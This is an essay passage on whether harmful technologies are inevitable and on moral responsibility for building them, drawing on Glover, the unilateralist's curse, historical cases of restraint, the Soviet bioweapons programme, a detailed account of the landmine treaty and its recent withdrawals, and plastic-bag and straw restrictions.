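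People overlook those 100 lives partly because of what Glover calls a size illusion. A donor to famine relief sees that her gift will not end the famine and concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone, even though it may save somebody's life. Similarly, one developer's decision whether to build a technology can make a difference even if someone else will probably build it.

Refusing to build a weapon can save lives even if someone else is certain to build it, as long as they finish later. Suppose the weapon would kill 100 people a year until a defence against it arrives in ten years. If the next builder needs a year to catch up, the refusal saves 100 lives.

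The calculation can also favour building. If a more careless rival's version would kill 1,200 people, refusing leads to 0.9 × 1,200, or 1,080, expected deaths, 80 more than building. This excuse differs from replaceability because it claims that building makes things better, and sceptics of restraint in AI often rely on it. It requires evidence about how deadly the rival's version would be. With these numbers, that version would have to kill more than 1,111 people before building became the less deadly choice.

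#### Harm that many people cause together

Most people who build a technology work in a large team or industry, and each can say that her own contribution is too small to matter. Glover replies with a story in which a hundred bandits find a hundred villagers about to eat lunch, with 100 baked beans on each plate. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing a single bean, so each bandit could claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers have no lunch. Each bandit has taken 100 beans, as many as one villager's lunch, and Glover concludes that each is responsible for a share of the total harm.

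He calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies to technologies whose harm grows with each contribution, as the harm from pollution does. An engineer who helps sell one more polluting engine cannot treat its effect as zero just because nobody can measure it.

The principle is less useful when an equally capable person would replace anyone who refuses. Each villager keeps one more bean if a bandit stays at home and nobody replaces him, but the laboratory makes the same weapons if an equally good chemist takes the first one's place. Glover distinguishes harms that accumulate from outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where votes beyond the winning one change nothing. A project with more willing chemists than it needs has passed such a threshold.

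One refusal can still have indirect effects. Glover describes spirals, in which a small change leads to others. For example, a party may lose votes because people expect it to lose. If respected chemists turn down weapons work, others may begin to feel ashamed of it, and the laboratory may have to pay more for worse staff.

#### Complicity

Other philosophers reject Glover's starting point and hold that people are responsible for what they do, even when somebody else would have done the same. A thief who robs a drunk man is guilty even if a second thief was waiting to rob him. CBHD makes this reply about cloning, arguing that people who give in to a supposedly inevitable technology become complicit in it.

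Bernard Williams's story of Jim tests the view that people should refuse to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway. A captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but will spare nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses so that he doesn't kill anyone himself, nineteen more people die. Many readers think his reason doesn't justify those deaths. Glover discusses Williams's concern for personal integrity as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who urged people to resolve that lies would not enter the world through them.

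The chemist's choice is much easier than Jim's. If she is right that her work makes no difference to the victims, then neither does her refusal, so she can stay out of it without anyone dying as a result. The fact that her work makes no difference is at most a reason why she may take the job, not why she should. The only reasons left for taking it are her salary and her interest in the work.

#### When everyone uses the excuse

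The excuse can also create the facts it relies on. If only ten chemists could do the work, each might take the job because the other nine would. Each would be right about the others, but if all ten refused, the laboratory would have no staff. Glover considers the possibility that if people generally believed harmless-seeming participation was permissible, they would use that belief to rationalise terrible behaviour.

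People also misjudge their rivals. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium could make extremely powerful bombs and hinting at German interest in it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) traces the Manhattan Project to that letter and adds that Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Einstein later regretted signing. The scientists' forecast of what Germany would do was wrong, though they could not have known that in 1939, and a small chance of a Nazi bomb may have justified the work.

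### The unilateralist's curse

Some harmful technologies will appear even if nobody is selfish and nobody is racing, because when many actors can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each considers whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour and releases the particles, so the planet cools.

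The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The bidders' average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest estimate sets the price. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each agent's estimate of a project equals its true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the bad project for a good one. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

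Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A simplified formula shows how the number of actors matters. Let n be the number of actors who could build something, and p the probability that any one of them does so. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one builds is therefore:

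1 − (1 − p)^n

| Actors able to build | Chance that each one builds | Chance that at least one builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |

If each of twenty actors has a 5% chance of building the technology, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The table shows two limits that reduce this risk without removing it. Halving the number of able actors, for example by controlling a scarce material, lowers it to 40%. Deterring all twenty, so that each has a 1% chance of building, cuts it to 18%.

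If these are chances per year, an 18% chance grows to about 87% over ten years, which is why the claim that the technology will be built anyway seems so plausible over long periods. The limit still delays the first builder, who appears on average after about five and a half years at 18% a year, compared with about a year and a half at 64%.

The formula also supports a better reply to the objection that someone else will build it. Suppose one of the twenty is about to go ahead, and each of the others has a 5% chance of building. If she builds, the harm is certain, but if she refrains, the chance that at least one of the other nineteen builds is about 62%. With 1,000 deaths at stake, refraining saves about 380 lives in expectation.

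Real actors rarely decide independently. If all twenty relied on the same report and either all built or all refrained, the chance that someone builds would be 5%. On the other hand, one actor's decision to start may push its rivals to start too. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions about any actual technology.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the curse, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could talk to the others first or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, an agent who is one of four should act only if she estimates the project's value to be above 1, whereas an estimate just above 0 would be enough if she were the only agent.

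This principle can also protect a bad consensus. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. That counts against deferring to the majority in general, but it does not affect the arithmetic, and the case for caution is stronger when a mistake is irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues also recognise the opposite error of building too little. If each of twenty governments can veto a beneficial project and has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%.

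### Searching history for restraint

People have tested the inevitability claim by collecting cases in which someone gave up a technology. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they count.

The writer Kevin Kelly searched for official bans on specific technologies by a nation, religious group or whole culture and found about 40 in 1,000 years, according to The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*. Japan outlawed guns for a century, and Ming China outlawed exploration ships for three centuries. Few other bans lasted as long, and recent ones were shorter. Kelly concludes that prohibitions are "in effect postponements".

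Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that had ended, so it cannot show that all bans end. Leaving out ongoing bans also makes recent bans look short, because a ban that began thirty years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than thirty years.

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote *Paths Untaken*, searched much more widely. He describes a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, with his subjective rating of how strong the restraint was. He calls the list preliminary and says many cases need much more investigation.

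The cases Maas describes in his essay for Verfassungsblog have little in common except that someone delayed or gave up a technology. For centuries, inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee stopped work on OGAS, an early computer network. Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Maas finds that moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure influenced the decision-makers in only a few cases. In others, the reasons were cost, political instability or infighting.

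AI Impacts was stricter, since its project on resisted temptations counts only valuable technologies that someone gave up because of harms to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, and then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations:

- Geoengineering to cool the planet could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented the experiments that would have to come first.
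- Some countries have rejected nuclear power at a cost of 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use sooner, saving 100,000 to 1 million lives, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

These estimates measure what society lost, which is different from what any particular decision-maker stood to gain. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this difference the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, a vaccine company might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier.

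The restraint was also partial. France kept building reactors while Italy banned them, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Restraint on geoengineering research weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says that most of the evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years, and much less concerns pauses of anything like 1,000 years.

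The value of partial restraint depends on the kind of harm. Each reactor that a country does not build means less nuclear waste, even if other countries keep building. But if a single builder could cause a global catastrophe, as AI Impacts thinks may be true of AI, restraint by everyone else would not remove the danger.

### What the lists miss

Maas believes the historical record understates how often people have shown restraint. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, but projects that were never built get little mention, if they were recorded at all. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) observes that outsiders still see little of the early decisions about whether to build an AI system.

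People who compile cases of technological restraint can also see it where there was none. Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century because they thought petrol cars were more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, finds that explanation too elaborate and points instead to batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If early electric cars were worse than petrol cars, their decline isn't evidence that people can resist a useful technology.

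None of these collections can show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. The completion conjecture allows for any delay, so delays don't refute it. But the cases do count against the stronger claim that people always build a valuable technology as soon as they can. Even if a government gives up a weapon for only 50 years, that affects two generations.

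### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Secrecy creates the opposite error, because observers can mistake a hidden programme for restraint. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and an observer who trusted the treaty would have concluded that the great powers had given up biological weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was then beginning a massive expansion of its programme.

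The Soviet government joined an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol, in 1928. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so the government went on developing them. The 1972 convention banned their development too, but it set up no body to check compliance.

A year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian company making medicines and vaccines. The cover was convincing because some of that work was real. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production sites, with the staff split about evenly between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes.

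Soviet officials also appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same. The United States had officially ended its own programme in 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think American intelligence may have spread false stories that the programme continued in secret. The premise of the replaceability argument was false in this case, since the other builder had stopped.

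The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a signature alone does not stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence that development is inevitable, because other governments with the same knowledge ended their programmes sooner. Chas (2022) dates the Soviet programme from 1928 or earlier to September 1992, about 65 years. The American programme lasted 27 years, and the joint British and Canadian one lasted 21 and ended in 1960, more than a decade before the convention. Japan's programme, however, ended involuntarily, with the country's defeat in 1945.

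Even the date when the Soviet biological weapons programme ended is uncertain. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to close it, but according to *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

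## The landmine treaty

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the landmine treaty has no standing team of inspectors. But a minefield is harder to hide than a laboratory, because people step on the mines and investigators can read the factory markings on the fragments. As a result, the public record of what governments have done under the ban since it took effect in 1999 is fairly good. The treaty now binds 162 countries, and five others have recently left.

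### How a mine works and why people object to it

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device that its victim sets off. The simplest kind lies just under the soil and explodes when someone steps on it, usually destroying a foot or part of a leg. Other kinds are set off by a tripwire and throw out metal fragments that can kill people nearby. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the military wing of Hamas has made a mine in Gaza that jumps about a metre into the air before it explodes and can reportedly cause casualties 100 metres away.

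Armies lay mines to slow an attack, to guard ground that few soldiers are watching, or to steer attackers towards places where defenders can shoot at them.

The moral objection to landmines starts with the fact that they explode under whoever steps on them. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but nobody is there to do so when a mine goes off. A soldier with a rifle can see that someone is a farmer and hold fire, whereas a soldier who lays a mine makes his last decision before anyone comes along.

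Mines also stay dangerous after the fighting ends, sometimes for decades. People living nearby often know the danger but plough the fields anyway because they have no other land. Children pick up explosives that look like toys. Children made up 36% of the civilian victims since 1999 whose ages are known, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The harm is irreversible, and much of it falls on people who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the mines, including some who were not yet born when soldiers laid them.

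Defenders of mines reply that armies can fence, mark and watch a minefield, and that engineers can build mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Both measures reduce the harm, but a retreating army stops watching its minefields, and a self-destructing mine is no better than other mines at telling combatants from civilians before it destroys itself. In 2015 the Russian designers of the POM-3 mine claimed that its sensor could tell them apart by their footsteps. Even if that were true, footsteps would not show whether a soldier was trying to surrender, and the laws of war also protect surrendering soldiers.

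### What the treaty forbids and allows

Article 1 of the treaty bans every stage from development to use. If it had banned only use, as the Geneva Protocol did for biological weapons, governments could have kept designing better mines and adding to their stockpiles in case they later decided to use them.

The definition in Article 2 depends on how a mine is designed to go off, so a homemade bomb with a pressure plate counts if a person's step is supposed to trigger it. The treaty allows the Russian MOB mine, which fires fragments in one direction, if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but forbids it if he attaches a tripwire.

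The exception for vehicle mines also covers those with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. This exception is hard to justify on humanitarian grounds alone, since a bus can set off a vehicle mine just as a tank can. It is easier to understand as a concession to armies, which value vehicle mines more than antipersonnel mines. The treaty makes no exception for antipersonnel mines that destroy themselves.

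A state party has ten years to clear its minefields and can ask the other parties for extensions of up to ten years each. It must destroy its stockpiles within four years, and the treaty allows no extension of that deadline. A government may keep some mines for training, but no more than the minimum it needs. In 2025, 62 states were keeping some, and Bangladesh and Finland had more than 12,000 each, which seems more than the minimum.

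Governments must also report every year on their mines and minefields. If one suspects another of cheating, it can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did so in July 2025 after several of its soldiers stepped on mines near the Cambodian border. It accused Cambodian troops of laying them recently, but Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British mine expert who studied pictures of them thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most, because floods could not have washed old mines clean and then reburied them neatly. Cambodia sent its explanation in October, but more than a year later the Los Angeles Times reported that nobody had yet confirmed who laid mines there.

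Under Article 20, any state party may withdraw if it notifies the other parties and the UN and fully explains its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country that is in an armed conflict on that date remains bound until the conflict ends. Article 19 forbids reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from part of the treaty.

The drafters evidently wanted to stop governments from leaving the treaty when they would be most tempted to use mines. As a side effect, the rule gives a government that fears a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

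### How the ban came about

In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Their staff worked in countries where mines were injuring people and keeping farmers off their land, and they decided that only a complete ban would solve the problem. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in the same month. In December 1993, according to the Bulgarian government, the UN General Assembly called for a general moratorium on exports.

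Governments first tried to strengthen the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limited how armies could use mines. They negotiated by consensus, so any government could block a change. According to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, negotiators failed to agree on reforms in January 1996. That April a frustrated Austrian delegate, Werner Ehrlich, informally drafted a total ban on the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of mines. His draft gave governments one year to destroy their stocks and five to clear their land. Later negotiators relaxed these deadlines but kept the broad prohibition.

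The consensus talks ended in May 1996 with stricter rules on mines but no ban. In October Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Governments that opposed a ban could no longer block one by withholding their consent.

Support grew quickly. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a ban, by 155 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Experts discussed a text in Vienna in February 1997. Representatives of 154 countries then met in Brussels, where 97 governments signed a declaration calling for final negotiations based on the Austrian draft. After less than three weeks of talks in Oslo that September, 89 states adopted the treaty, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

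The rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, which weakened the position of the United States. American negotiators wanted an exception for Korea, among other changes. The Arms Control Association reports that supporters of a ban overwhelmingly rejected the American amendments. It also notes that the main alternative, the Conference on Disarmament, worked by consensus and was unlikely to produce an agreement soon. The most popular option there was to start with rules on trade in mines and proceed step by step.

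On 3 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China did not. Canada and its allies had chosen a strict treaty without those powers over a weaker one that might have included them. Egypt and Iran still complain that the negotiations took place outside the UN. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, and opponents of autonomous weapons later borrowed its methods.

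### Do armies need mines?

Many governments would not have signed if their generals had insisted that mines were essential. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), an International Committee of the Red Cross study written by the retired British military engineer Patrick Blagden, reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Minefields delayed attackers only if soldiers watched them and fired on anyone trying to get through. In the confusion of battle, even professional armies found it hard to lay and map mines properly, and many mines killed or obstructed the soldiers who had laid them. Dozens of senior officers from several countries endorsed the study's conclusions.

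The study does not show that mines are useless, because a weapon that does not decide a war can still save a platoon. The Red Cross had also been calling for a ban since 1994, so it was not neutral on the question.

But some commanders who would have to fight without mines reached similar conclusions much later. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised their government to stay in the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that antipersonnel mines are only a small addition to other obstacles and work poorly against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units. He added that watching minefields day and night would take many people in peacetime, and that more modern weapons could have the same or a greater effect.

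Governments that kept their mines mostly argue that their situation is different. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN in 2024 that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. South Korea faces a large hostile army across a border close to its capital. Singapore defended every state's right to acquire arms for legitimate self-defence and warned that a blanket ban could be counterproductive. On this view, a country with few soldiers and a powerful neighbour gains more from delaying an attack by a few hours than the average country does, so evidence about armies in general doesn't settle whether it needs mines.

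Even along such a border, mines have drawbacks for the side that lays them. In 2024 South Korea's military reported that mines had killed and injured North Korean soldiers who were laying them in the zone between the two countries. Monsoon rain had also washed away some of the North's mines, and the South warned its own people that mines might drift across the border.

The war in Ukraine is the most important new evidence. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine there since February 2022, and its minefields helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) cites analysts who think mines could also help Ukraine slow Russian advances. This makes it difficult to argue that mines no longer matter in modern war. However, Russia also laid vehicle mines in its 2023 minefields and covered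 them with artillery and drones. The treaty bans only antipersonnel mines, and nobody has separated their contribution from that of the other defences.

On this evidence, most armies could give up antipersonnel mines without losing much military capability, because they had substitutes. It is less clear that a country defending a long land border against a larger army could do the same. Treaty membership fits that conclusion. India, Pakistan, Vietnam and both Koreas never joined, and the countries that have now left all border Russia or its ally Belarus.

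### Stockpiles, factories and minefields

The destruction of stockpiles is the treaty's clearest achievement. Human Rights Watch (2026), summarising the campaign's 2026 report, says that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Of the 162 states parties, 157 report having no stockpile. Greece and Ukraine still have mines that they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively. The destroyed mines can no longer injure anyone, though nobody can say how many of them armies would otherwise have laid.

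Production has fallen too. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and by 2025 as many as 40 had stopped, including four that had never joined the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The campaign listed 12 producers in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Its list includes countries that only refuse to rule out production, such as Singapore, whose only known manufacturer had stopped making mines by 2015. Only India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea seem to be producing or developing mines now. India ordered 700,000 of a new type called Nipun, and a South Korean company is developing mines that artillery can scatter, with mass production due in 2030.

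The ban has also influenced some groups that could not sign it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts at least 70 armed groups that have promised since 1997 to stop using mines, though none made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025. Such promises are hard to track because the groups often split or disappear. Rebels and jihadist groups still lay homemade mines in Colombia, Myanmar, Pakistan and much of the Sahel.

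Clearing land has been much slower than destroying stocks. By 2026, 32 states parties had cleared all their known minefields, most recently Oman and Croatia. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but only five countries finished between then and the campaign's 2025 report. Of the 32 states parties that still had deadlines to meet, 26 had been working on clearance for 20 years or more.

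Governments declared about 1,115 square kilometres of land safe in 2024, but 80% of that came from non-technical survey, in which researchers check records, interview residents and conclude that an area is not mined after all. The total can therefore give a misleading impression of how much land deminers cleared. Deminers destroyed about 105,600 antipersonnel mines that year.

A lack of money or access is often a bigger obstacle to clearance than the number of mines. Niger has only 0.18 square kilometres left to clear, but it obtained its fifth extension in 2024 because it lacks funds and trained people and because armed groups threaten the area. Mauritania's deminers had to stop partway through a minefield when the money ran out. The world spent 1.07 billion dollars on mine clearance, aid to victims and related work in 2024. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year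 high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), clearance slowed in 2025, and a freeze on American foreign aid disrupted programmes around the world.

### Counting the casualties

Casualty figures from before and after the treaty measure different things, so comparing them does not show how well it has worked. The preamble's "hundreds of people every week" was a rough estimate of all the people mines killed or injured. Taken literally, it means at least 200 a week, or more than 10,000 a year. The later figures count only the individual victims researchers could identify, and they miss anyone whose injury nobody reported. An estimate of all victims will normally be higher than a count of known ones, even if the true number has not changed.

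The later counts also cover weapons that the treaty does not ban. They include victims of vehicle mines and of explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and cluster bomblets. In 2024, manufactured antipersonnel mines accounted for 1,540 of 6,279 casualties and improvised mines for another 2,077, together about 58% of the total.

In 2025 the campaign recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020.

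| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded casualties | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Civilians, where status was known | 90% | 84% |
| Children among civilians, where age was known | 46% | 50% |
| Casualties in Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| Casualties in Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Casualties in Afghanistan | 624 | almost 500 |

Human Rights Watch reports 5,078 civilians among the 6,929 casualties, which is 73% of the total and 84% of the roughly 6,000 people whose status was known. Some news reports wrongly applied the 84% to all casualties. The total is probably too low, as the campaign's experts concede in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026).

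Recorded casualties have not fallen steadily over the longer term. Common Dreams reports 165,724 recorded casualties between 1999 and the campaign's 2025 report, or about 6,400 a year. The 2024 figure was close to that average, and the 2025 figure was about 9% above it. Better recording could hide some real progress. But casualties from manufactured antipersonnel mines, which the treaty was written to eliminate, tripled between 2020 and 2024 and reached their highest level since 2011.

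Much of the recent increase comes from Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty and had half of all recorded casualties in 2025. In Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, Burma News International reports 545 casualties for 2022 and 1,003 for 2023, and the total doubled in 2024. In Syria, casualties rose after the fall of the Assad government, as families returned to mined land.

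Joining the treaty would not necessarily have protected these countries. Both have had civil wars, which cause casualties whatever a government has signed, and Afghanistan has one of the highest tolls in the world even though it is a state party. Of the 54 countries and areas with casualties in 2025, 39 belong to the treaty. Many of their victims stepped on old mines or on devices laid by armed groups. A ban on new mines doesn't clear the old ones and does little to stop armed groups from laying more.

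### Why five countries left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that military threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" about new weapons to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that his country would leave too. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat, but that withdrawal would give it more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

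All five had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. Now they asked why they should do without a weapon that a likely attacker had in large numbers and had never agreed to give up. The three Baltic states had left by 27 December 2025, Finland by 10 January 2026 and Poland by 20 February. They were the first countries to leave the treaty.

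Critics replied first that the armies concerned had not asked for mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines cites the Latvian assessment of January 2024 and Andrus Merilo, the commander of Estonia's forces, who told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that Estonia could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Finland's defence forces had written in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. The Finnish government ordered a new review, which ended in March 2025, but did not publish the result.

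The ministers could answer that Merilo said there was "currently no need" to leave, and that a government can want an option its army does not need yet, particularly if Article 20 would prevent it from leaving once a war had begun. But they recommended leaving only three months after his statement. They did not publicly explain what had changed, or what mines would do that the weapons praised by the Latvian commander could not.

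Other critics pointed to the civilians who would live with the mines. The president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected the idea that any antipersonnel mine is "safe" and credited the treaty with reducing civilian casualties. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the withdrawals could weaken the protection of civilians and undo two decades of work on a rule that had saved countless lives. A defender of withdrawal could reply that a Russian occupation would also be terrible for civilians. That would be a good reason to lay mines if they made an occupation much less likely, which depends on their disputed military value.

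The remaining objection is that withdrawal affects other countries. If a government may give up a humanitarian rule as soon as it feels threatened, the rule protects hardly anyone, because governments mostly want mines when they feel threatened. At a treaty meeting in June 2025, the African Group of states feared that withdrawal would undermine confidence in the convention. Austria worried about the effect on the laws of war in general. Axworthy and 20 other public figures argued that keeping the treaty was a strategic necessity as well as a moral duty.

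More than 100 Nobel laureates and 80,000 petitioners also expressed concern, but most governments did not. The campaign counted at least 22 states parties that had objected, about 13% of the membership, and called the public reaction "relatively muted".

### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because Article 20 would have kept it bound by the treaty until its war with Russia ended. In July 2025 it instead notified the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until then. Some newspapers wrongly described this as a withdrawal.

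Ukraine's lawyers cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argued that when Ukraine signed the mine ban, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Russia then invaded and laid mines on a huge scale.

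The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, replies that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", which must include war, and that a temporary suspension would be the kind of exception that the ban on reservations rules out. An invasion is also not a fundamental change in the relevant sense, because the treaty's drafters foresaw war and wrote rules for it. Ukraine may not have expected a war like this one, but it knew it was accepting those rules.

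The campaign adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention makes the change-of-circumstances rule inapplicable during armed conflict. This point is weaker than the others, because Article 73 leaves the matter open. It only provides that the convention does not "prejudge" questions about treaties that arise from the outbreak of hostilities. The better argument rests on Article 20 of the mine ban, under which a country at war cannot escape the treaty by withdrawing with six months' notice. It would be strange if that country could escape at once by suspending the treaty.

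Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that several governments sent formal objections to the UN. None of this has stopped Ukraine from using mines. It received antipersonnel mines from the United States in late 2024, despite the long-standing American moratorium on exports. In its official report of April 2025, Ukraine denied producing any, but Ukrainian groups were already appealing on social media for money to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers. Human Rights Watch concludes that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly made mines, including types that drones can drop.

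The legal case against Ukraine is strong, but the moral case is less clear. Ukraine is defending its own territory against an invader that uses the same weapon, and its citizens will bear most of the risk from the mines it lays. It can at least claim to act on their behalf, which Russia cannot. But children who walk across those fields in twenty years will not have agreed to that risk, and Ukrainian mines will be as dangerous to them as Russian ones.

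### New mines and new members

Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), production could begin as early as the end of 2026. Polish officials have talked of laying mines along Poland's borders and exporting them to allies. Finland intends to start making one million in 2028. If both countries carry out these plans, they will add about 16 million mines to the world's stocks, more than a quarter of the number that states parties have destroyed since 1999. Latvia and Lithuania have also announced plans to develop or acquire mines.

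The United States has moved in the same direction. It largely limited its use of antipersonnel mines to Korea in 2022, but the Trump administration reversed earlier restrictions in 2025. Researchers who examined images from Iran think American aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated areas there in March 2026. They identified these as anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty would permit even if the United States were a party.

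Meanwhile, three countries joined, including the Marshall Islands, which ratified the treaty in March 2025, more than 27 years after signing it, and Tonga, which acceded that June. These two gave up little, since neither faces a threat that mines could help repel.

Lebanon's decision is more significant. For two decades its governments had expressed interest in the treaty but stayed out, citing the security situation. It joined on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict, while Finland was leaving in peacetime. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people in Lebanon between 2015 and 2024, and that almost 16 square kilometres of land were still mined. The treaty took effect for Lebanon on 1 November 2026, which gives it until November 2030 to destroy any stocks and until November 2036 to clear its minefields.

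## Restrictions on single-use plastics

A plastic straw, unlike a landmine, hardly ever injures anyone. Someone drinks through it for a few minutes and throws it away. People object to plastic straws because of their number. According to Průmyslová ekologie's *Jaký je dopad směrnice o jednorázových plastech?*, the Czech environment ministry puts annual sales in its country at about 300 million, or nearly 30 per resident. Most go into bins, but some reach rivers and beaches, where they do not rot.

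### Small harms that add up

Plastic bags show the same pattern on a larger scale. Kenya's environmental regulator, NEMA, said in its *Chairman statement on ban of plastic bags* that the country's supermarkets alone hand out 100 million of them. Bags blocked drains and contributed to floods in major cities, and studies found plastic bags in the stomachs of more than half the cattle on the outskirts of towns. Neither the floods nor the cattle deaths could be traced to individual shoppers.

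Each shopper can therefore say, truthfully, that her own bag made almost no difference. Glover's bandits could say the same about each bean they took. He replies that each bandit still caused a small share of a large harm, and the same is true of each shopper. To estimate her share roughly, suppose people in a town take a million free bags a year, and the bags that blow away cost the town 50,000 euros in cleaning and blocked drains. The average cost is 5 cents a bag.

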